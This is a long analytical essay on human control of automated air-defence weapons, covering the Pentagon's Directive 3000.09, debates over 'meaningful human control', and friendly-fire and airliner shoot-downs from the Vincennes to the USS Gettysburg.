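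Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon's revised directive left its standard as ambiguous as before. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also notes the lack of a clear definition, which a Senate defence bill would try to supply. There is a good reason for the flexibility, however: requiring the same scrutiny for shooting down a rocket as for bombing a building would make either rocket defence impossible or bombing too easy. But without a minimum standard, an outsider can hardly ever show that the department has broken its own rule.

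"Meaningful" is not precise either. The Cove reports that Britain's rules for military AI require "appropriate human oversight", while its wider doctrine commits it to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". This is close to the American position, but uses the campaigners' term. A government's choice of phrase therefore matters less than whether it would refuse to use a weapon below some minimum level of understanding.

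### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The first major update, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, wrote a commentary on the update, *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023).

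The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for engagement. The weapon doesn't have to use AI, so a Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also fires by itself, but its design lets an operator stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording allows some damage, so an operator who stops a gun after it has destroyed one friendly drone, but before it fires at the next, may have done everything the definition requires.

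A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and rank targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. By this definition most of Ukraine's interceptor drones are semi-autonomous, because a pilot picks the target before the drone takes over. The operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An operator who approves five drones on the screen together is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who tells the system to shoot every Shahed it finds is using an autonomous one, even though both may know similarly little about each drone.

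Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give approval at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding.

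Before development, these officials must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt for instructions. The design and the plan for using the weapon must also account for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, the officials look for evidence from realistic tests, including evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

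A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review process if the military need is urgent. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department won't discuss particular weapons, so outsiders can't judge how strict the process is.

Many air defences are exempt from this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on occupied bases, vehicles or ships. The 2012 version covered only local defence. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects. A separate exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, so an automatic jammer may not need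 senior approval even if nobody supervises it.

Exempt weapons still have to go through testing, operator training and legal review, and they must meet the general requirement of appropriate judgement. Officials also have to document why a weapon qualifies. But the explicit check on risks to non-targets is part of the senior review, which exempt weapons skip, so assessing those risks is left to the ordinary testers and lawyers.

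### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* misdescribed the existing rules, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this. The official may have been counting the commander's decision to deploy the weapon as part of the loop, but by that reasoning a land mine also has a human in the loop.

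The same mistake had occurred in counter-drone work. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". An office with that belief could have bought more cautious systems than the rules required. Some critics of the rules might welcome that result, but it would not have been a safeguard, because a successor who read the directive correctly could drop the extra caution.

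The dispute also concerns software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the decision to strike is moving into the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. This would matter for a system like Lattice, because a radar, a gun and a command program may not look like autonomous weapons separately, but under this definition they would form one if the program could select a target and order the gun to fire.

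Their proposal is sound for software that can start an engagement. But they write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that ranks tracks for an operator, or even one that schedules ammunition deliveries. Senior officials who had to review all of these would have less time for the dangerous ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours tightening the existing definitions. The directive's text supports this more modest approach, because the existing test already depends on what a system does. The department could state that command software that can fire without approval counts as part of the weapon system.

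Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that the revision will remove people from decisions to kill. Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would still like Congress to write the human role into law. His trust is reasonable when it comes to missed targets and misfires, because those harm the military itself, but the military suffers much less when a weapon works perfectly and destroys a civilian aircraft.

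### Bode and Watts on the lowered standard

Bode and Watts think that armed forces have been lowering the standard of human control for decades without announcing it. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world, then examined four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, to see what the operators could do in practice.

Bode and Watts conclude that control has become "meaningless" in two ways. First, the operator often can't deliberate during a particular engagement, because the system works too fast, its tasks are too complex and the job demands too much. Second, control has come to mean less over the years, as machines took over more tasks and operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively watching it. They describe the operator's remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex", because the operator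 has little to do for hours and then has to understand in seconds what the machine has been doing.

According to Bode and Watts, this practice has produced an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is acceptable that no government ever debated. Specialists in how people work with machines recognised the problem, and armed forces changed some of their procedures, but nobody seriously reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. Bode and Watts worry that if a treaty requires meaningful control while armed forces have grown used to calling supervision of a screen "control", the treaty may approve what it was supposed to prevent.

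To prevent this, they propose three conditions for every decision to attack a target:

- The operator understands how the system chooses targets and knows its weaknesses, such as a tendency to misclassify certain tracks.
- The operator knows enough about the situation.
- The operator is able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much.

The operator must also be able to abort the attack. Bode and Watts want international law to prohibit weapons that make these conditions impossible to meet. They consider rigorous training necessary but warn that it can't make up for a role that no person could perform.

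These conditions are demanding, but they are much easier to test than whether control is "meaningful". In an exercise, an examiner could hide a friendly aircraft among 20 drones and count how many crews notice it before the system fires. If hardly any do, the operators are not exercising control, even if they are formally responsible for it.

Meeting all three conditions would not prevent every mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he commanded an American Ranger platoon. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He trusted them and authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions, but he admits that software might have helped him by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions.

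Bode and Watts's historical claim is harder to establish than their account of what operators face today. A catalogue of features shows what the machines can do but doesn't measure how much control earlier crews had. Second World War anti-aircraft gunners firing into the dark may have known less about their targets than a Patriot crew does. Because the four detailed cases all ended in disaster, they can show how supervision fails but not how often it does.

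The American directive provides more direct evidence of a falling standard. The Pentagon exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review in 2012, then widened the exemption in 2023, two years after Bode and Watts published their study. Their study concerned an unspoken norm and the directive is a written rule, but the rule changed in the direction they described.

### Control before the attack

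Supporters of automated air defence reply that people can exercise control before an engagement begins. Engineers decide what the software may treat as a target, and testers measure how often it makes mistakes. Commanders write the rules of engagement and decide where, and for how long, the weapon may fire by itself. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) presents design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life as measures to use alongside meaningful human control.

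Iron Dome's mistaken launches in March 2018 support this reply. Unlike the crew, the officers who had raised the system's sensitivity had time to think and colleagues to consult, so it makes sense to hold their decision to a high standard.

Bode and Watts accept that technical limits and limits on use matter, but they consider the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use decisive. The best reason for their view is that control exercised earlier depends on a forecast. A commander who permits automatic fire until midnight is predicting that nothing harmless will enter the zone before then. If a rescue helicopter flies into the zone at eleven, only somebody at the console can stop the weapon from firing on it.

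This matters more where there is more air traffic. The expected number of wrong engagements is roughly the number of harmless aircraft entering the zone per hour, times the hours the system spends in automatic mode, times the share of those aircraft it mistakes for threats. Suppose it mistakes one in 1,000. At a remote outpost where a harmless aircraft enters the zone every 20 hours, an hour in automatic mode carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a wrong engagement. Next to an airport with 30 flights an hour, the chance is about 3 in 100, or 600 times as high. Airliners broadcast their identity, so the system should mistake fewer of them, but its error rate would have to be 600 times lower to bring the risk down to the outpost's.

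Earlier control therefore works well in an empty sky but badly in a busy one. It also works better with fixed rules than with trained classifiers, because nobody can list in advance every object a classifier will mistake for a drone, and this makes the commander's forecast less reliable.

### A laser over sleeping soldiers

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, has defended autonomous weapons with the example of a laser that shoots down drones approaching a base at night while its soldiers sleep. Few people would insist that a human fire the laser if the soldiers would die because nobody was awake to do it.

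The example is persuasive because it combines four premises. The target is a machine, so the laser kills nobody. The area is closed, so anything flying there is probably hostile. A person would be too slow to approve each shot. And a mistake would do little harm, perhaps destroying a bird or a hobbyist's drone. If all four are true, requiring human approval would get soldiers killed and protect almost nothing.

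Critics can object that calling the target a machine assumes the software has identified it correctly, which is what human approval is supposed to check. The laser fires at whatever its sensors report as a drone, and that could be a light aircraft with people aboard. The objection is weak for rockets but much stronger for large, slow drones such as the Shahed, which flies at roughly the speed of a small propeller plane.

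A base's fences keep out people, but not birds, lost hobby drones, medical helicopters or the base's own aircraft. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. The low airspace around a base often meets none of these conditions. A commander can close that airspace, and the premise then holds, but someone has to enforce the closure and keep every friendly unit informed of it.

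Whether a person is too slow depends on the attack. A single slow drone usually leaves ample time, while jets and large swarms may leave almost none. The sleeping soldiers are also somewhat irrelevant, because a base under threat keeps a watch, and the watch crew would approve the shots. A crew that is too slow to approve a shot is usually too slow to veto one, so in those cases a supporter of the exception can't cite the operator's stop switch as protection against the first error.

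The harm from a mistaken laser shot depends on what it hits, however little the shot costs. Burning a bird does almost no harm, but damaging a friendly helicopter could kill more people than the drone would have. A beam that misses its target keeps going and can endanger pilots or satellites far beyond the base. A downed drone with a warhead may also fall on the people the laser was protecting. Supporters of automatic fire can fairly answer that holding fire can kill people too, as the deaths at Tower 22 showed. This justifies automatic fire when the expected deaths from missed drones clearly exceed those from wrong engagements, and someone has to estimate both numbers for the particular base.

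Michael's argument holds for the case he describes if the airspace is closed and the attack is too large or too fast for the watch crew to handle. It shows that a ban on every weapon that fires by itself would be a bad rule. It does not support autonomous weapons that hunt people or search a wide area, because none of the four premises can be relied on in those cases.

The directive is slightly stricter than the example suggests. Its exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which must be designed to let an operator intervene. If everyone is meant to be asleep, no operator could intervene, so the laser would arguably need the full senior review. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, would be one of the three officials deciding whether to approve its development.

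### Four cases

The definitions lead to different answers in four situations an air defence crew might face. The table applies Bode and Watts's conditions to each individual engagement. In all four situations, an operator is watching and the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack.

| Situation | Under Directive 3000.09 | Bode and Watts's conditions | Control through earlier limits |
|---|---|---|---|
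| Ship's gun in automatic mode at sea | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Not met | Strong |
| Base defence that fires unless an operator objects within ten seconds | Autonomous, exempt | Possibly met for one drone, not for a swarm | Depends on the site |
| Automatic fire for one hour at a remote outpost | Autonomous, exempt | Not met | Strong |
| The same order beside a civilian airport | Autonomous, exempt | Not met | Weak |

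A ship's crew understands the gun's simple rules and can usually see from other sensors that the surrounding sea is empty, which satisfies Bode and Watts's first two conditions. The third isn't met, because each engagement is over in seconds and the crew can't question it. Almost nobody outside the academic debate considers this a scandal, and it probably isn't one. If a gun that shoots only at fast objects about to hit the ship, in open water, fails the standard, then either the standard is too strict or limits set before the engagement should count partly as human control.

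With the ten-second veto, the directive classes the weapon as autonomous if it fires when the operator does nothing. If it holds fire instead, the operator is selecting the targets and the weapon is semi-autonomous. The operator sees the same screen for the same ten seconds either way. Bode and Watts would ask what the operator could learn in that time. With one target and a good camera picture, ten seconds may be enough to notice that the supposed drone is a helicopter. With 20 targets, the operator has half a second for each, which is too little time for the veto to be a meaningful check.

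Under the one-hour order, the commander makes one decision for the whole period instead of one for each shot. The commander can meet all three of Bode and Watts's conditions when giving the order, by asking how the weapon chooses targets, what else is flying and why the staff recommend automatic fire, but nobody meets them when the weapon fires. This seems acceptable at a remote outpost, where the situation is unlikely to change within the hour. The time limit is important because an order without one would soon rest on information that nobody had checked.

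If the commander gives the same order with the same weapon next to the airport, the directive still exempts the weapon. The exemption depends on what the weapon defends and what it attacks, not on who else is nearby. A careful officer would still refuse to give the order, or would keep requiring approval for each shot, because automatic fire there would not allow an appropriate level of human judgement. The laws of war and the rules of engagement would support that decision. But this protection depends on the officer and the lawyers, because the exemption means that the senior officials who would have asked about risks to non-targets are not involved.

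The airport case is the strongest argument for a minimum standard, but the ship's gun is the best reason not to apply one to every shot. Under a workable rule, limits set in advance could replace human approval of each shot only where few harmless aircraft can enter the zone, the weapon's errors are well known, and the order expires before conditions are likely to change. Most busy airbases would fail the first condition unless they suspended flights.

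### Defensive systems in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Bode and Watts, most participants in the debate assume that strict limits keep air defences under human control. Delegates have concentrated on future weapons and paid little attention to air defences, which have the longest record of firing automatically.

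Bode and Watts asked governments to make their actual practice public so that diplomats could examine it before defining "meaningful" human control. The request makes sense even for supporters of automated defence, because a treaty drafted without understanding how a Phalanx works might prohibit it by accident. Governments have an obvious reason to refuse, since an enemy would benefit from knowing exactly when a system fires by itself.

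Australia was not among the 42 states that backed meaningful human control in September 2025. The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive and in line with those of its American and British allies. The expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its mandate was to finish work on the elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. It is unclear whether the group agreed on anything about defensive systems at its 2026 sessions.

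A treaty could exempt defensive weapons as a category, as the Pentagon's directive largely does, or set conditions that many of them would meet. The International Committee of the Red Cross has favoured conditions since 2021. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and allowing the others only against military objects, for a limited time and in a limited area, under human supervision and where no civilians are present. Those limits could permit a ship's gun on the open sea but would rule out a battery beside a civilian airport, even one that fired only at drones.

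## When human supervision of air defence has failed

Two of the worst mistakes in air defence destroyed airliners that had just taken off from Iranian airports. An American warship shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988, and an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. In both cases a person chose to fire. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were much more automated, and their crews did not stop the software when it was wrong. Supervision can therefore fail because people trust bad data or because they disregard good data, and correcting one of these problems can make the other worse.

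### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. About seven minutes after its radar first detected the plane, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

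Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). His team compared what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes and found that the two differed on nearly every important point.

| | Ship's data at launch | Crew's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
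| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | A code in the mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The false identification began with a design flaw. When an operator selected an aircraft on the screen to query its IFF, the equipment kept receiving replies from the place where the aircraft had been when it was selected, even after it had moved on. One operator left the Airbus selected for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still covering the area near the airfield and probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked there. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens that the captain was watching.

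After that, a petty officer tracking the aircraft began calling out that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously alters or rejects data that doesn't fit what they already believe. The captain's main air defence adviser passed the reports on as fact. He could have checked them by glancing at the console in front of him, but said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

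Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He considered firing when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited until it was within about 10. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The ship also broadcast repeated warnings, but the airline pilot was probably talking to air traffic controllers and not listening to the emergency frequency.

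Other people could have intervened. Two crew members on the nearby frigate USS Sides thought the aircraft was an airliner. The ship's captain turned his attention elsewhere after judging that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The published timeline records no warning from the Sides to the Vincennes. Rogers's superiors approved the engagement on condition that he warn the aircraft first, but they had no live data link to check what he told them.

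Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on its data. This is the best evidence in the case for trusting machines more. But Aegis could not tell an Airbus from a fighter, and although it collected the right data, it presented them badly, leaving altitude, the most useful clue, off the large screens.

Senior officers disagreed about whether correct reports would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible attacker. Crowe's reasoning also points to a risk of automation. An operator following a standing procedure had labelled the Airbus "unknown,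 assumed enemy" as soon as it flew out over the water. A computer programmed to shoot any aircraft with this label that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have fired.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

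The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software had worked as programmed but that its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have, so a jet coming in to land could meet the criteria.

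Several other protections had failed before the Tornado appeared. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

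The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and said the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

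The second shoot-down, in April, happened while a precaution adopted after the first was in place. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the software misidentified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

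In this case the machine produced the false track, and a person unknowingly gave the order that released the missile. The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

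In both accidents, a human was on the loop, as the term is usually used. The F/A-18 case is more troubling because commanders had added a human step and the operator performing it did not know what that step would do. Operators can only control a system through a veto or an approval if they understand which mode it is in.

### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing harmless flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where its rules handled ambiguous objects poorly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode.

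With ballistic missiles, crews could no longer handle the calculations and timing themselves. After Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust its automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble. A senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley's first explanation is that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory to study the accidents, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who has not been following the air picture must reconstruct it in that minute. Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to do this reliably.

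Operators also lose skills when a machine does the work. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and that their ability to track aircraft had "atrophied". After 1991 the Army had also cut training and used less experienced crews because it wrongly assumed that a more automated weapon needs less expertise.

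Finally, the Army taught crews to trust Patriot without question. Training rewarded them for completing drills correctly, not for noticing when the system was wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, reached a similar view of the training and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's analysis suggests that this will help only if crews know enough to make the extra decisions. The officer in the F/A-18 case already had a decision to make and misunderstood it.

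The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, made the most drastic change. After the second shoot-down, it forbade the batteries to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents but effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could arrive before permission was given. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

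The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors now use scenarios like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Tests of new software still produced similar errors, especially when events departed from the script.

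His account is one insider's interpretation, and two accidents cannot show how much each cause contributed. It still deserves weight because he made the diagnosis 11 years before the accidents. He says his field can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make but not how many. He also supports automatic fire against a large missile attack, where a crew that distrusts the system could be as dangerous as one that trusts it too much.

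### Tehran in 2020 and the Red Sea in 2024

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting American retaliation for its missile attack on bases in Iraq. It raised its air defence alert at about 4 a.m. and put the military in charge of clearing civilian flights. According to World of Aviation, the military cleared Ukraine International Airlines 752 at 6.10 a.m. Less than five minutes later, a missile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired on the plane, killing all 176 people aboard.

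Iran says the crew had not realigned the unit's radar after moving it. Iran's initial account put the error at 107 degrees, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), and its final account put it at 105. With a 105-degree error, an aircraft to the southeast, on a true bearing of 135 degrees, would appear at 240 degrees, roughly southwest. The radar detected a real aircraft, but the airliner seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq rather than from Tehran's airport.

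The operator classified the aircraft as a threat and tried to report it to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes Iran's statement that he fired without receiving a reply, which the rules forbade. The aircraft was flying normally and its transponder was broadcasting. According to AirlineGeeks' *Iran Acknowledges Responsibility for Downing Passenger Jet* (2020), he fired a second missile 30 seconds later, so he could have stopped after the first.

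If this account is true, the main errors were human. The crew set up the radar wrongly, and the operator fired without permission. The machine contributed by displaying a false direction without alerting anyone. But Iran holds almost all the evidence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called the scenario plausible and noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it.

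A Canadian government team also thought misalignment likely. It argued in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that a competent unit should have noticed the error during the roughly six hours it was probably operating. The team's chapter *Command and Control Failures* adds that a military operations centre had access to civilian radar data and flight details. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed this information to the missile unit. The people who could have prevented the shoot-down may therefore have known the aircraft's identity.

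On 22 December 2024, the American Navy made a mistake closer to the Tornado case. During a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group. The ship had misidentified the jet, which was configured to refuel other aircraft, as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The pilot at first assumed the Gettysburg's missile was heading for a Houthi weapon, then saw it turn towards him. Both aviators ejected safely, Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

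The Navy's investigation described a series of failures before the launch. Like the Patriot crews, the Gettysburg's crew was looking for missiles in airspace where its own side's aircraft were flying. More than two decades of improvements in computers and networks had not removed the risk of mistaking a friendly jet for a missile.

### Why a 99 per cent accurate system can mostly be wrong

Harmless objects other than birds can also cause an accurate classifier to raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time about both hostile and harmless objects, and it assesses 1,000 objects, two of which are hostile. The crew would get about 12 alarms, 10 of them false.

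The same classifier's alarms are much more reliable in a mass attack. If 900 of the 1,000 objects are hostile, the classifier flags 891 of them and wrongly flags one of the 100 harmless ones, so an alarm has a 99.9 per cent chance of being real.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003 while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The table applies the imaginary 99 per cent classifier to these figures, counting each flight once, and to an assumed peacetime case in which one object in 100,000 is hostile.

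| Situation | Harmless objects | Hostile objects | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few threats | 998 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Mass attack | 100 | 900 | 1 | 891 | 99.9% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| American airspace in peacetime | 99,999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Patriot's real record was far better than this. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so by this crude measure it was right 99.995 per cent of the time. But those two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. To reduce that share to 1 per cent with the same number of enemy missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, 22 times lower than its actual rate.

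This calculation simplifies what happened. Up to 60 Patriot units were watching, so the same aircraft could pass several of them, and each could make a mistake. And the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track, not because the software misclassified the jet itself. But the general problem remains that commanders were using a mode suited to heavy missile attacks in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

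A second check helps far more if it uses different information from the first. Israel's paired radar operators both used the same information. In the example with two hostile objects, suppose a person checks each of the 12 alarms against different information and is also right 99 per cent of the time. The expected number of false alarms falls from 10 to 0.1, and about 95 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. In the Tornado case, the IFF query was a separate check, but it could not distinguish the friendly jet from a missile because the jet's transponder was broken.

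In peacetime American airspace, the number of harmless aircraft matters more than any likely improvement in the software. In the last row of the table, even a classifier that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would raise about 10 false alarms for each real one. Many drones fly over American bases without permission, but far fewer are hostile, and a classifier cannot tell which ones are.

### Experiments on automation bias

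Researchers can directly test how well people check a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. Participants received advice from either a human or an AI and could then change their answers. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described.

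This suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could leave operators overconfident, which fits Hawley's complaint about training. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge and did not assign it at random, so something else about the people with a little knowledge may explain their behaviour. The participants were members of the public whose answers put no lives at risk, and no officer had spent months telling them to trust the system. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how trust varies between people than of how often a Patriot crew would accept a false target.

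An older laboratory study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) is closer to the job of supervision. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and some without one. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Students are not air defence crews either, but following a wrong recommendation in this way closely resembles accepting a false label on a radar screen.

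Neither experiment explains the error on the Vincennes, where the crew believed one another instead of the computer. Training operators only to distrust machines could make that kind of error more likely. Operators need to know which information is reliable. On the Vincennes, the altitude reading was much more reliable than the IFF match.

### The case for trusting the machine more

Supporters of automation answer, correctly, that people make fatal mistakes without it and that slow defences get people killed. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In the same war, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

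*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, argues that Pentagon policy overestimates both human judgement and the time available for it. In its fictional scenario, a destroyer sails near a Chinese-held reef with its Aegis air-defence system set to require an operator's permission to fire. The crew has less than five seconds to respond to a volley of supersonic missiles, and the ship's defences fire too late. Because the scenario is fictional, it cannot show how often this would happen, but China has installed such missiles on the reef.

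In May 1987, 14 months before the Vincennes disaster, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark never fired back. The Navy then made it clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. That was a sensible response, but it contributed to the Vincennes's wrongful shoot-down. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers.

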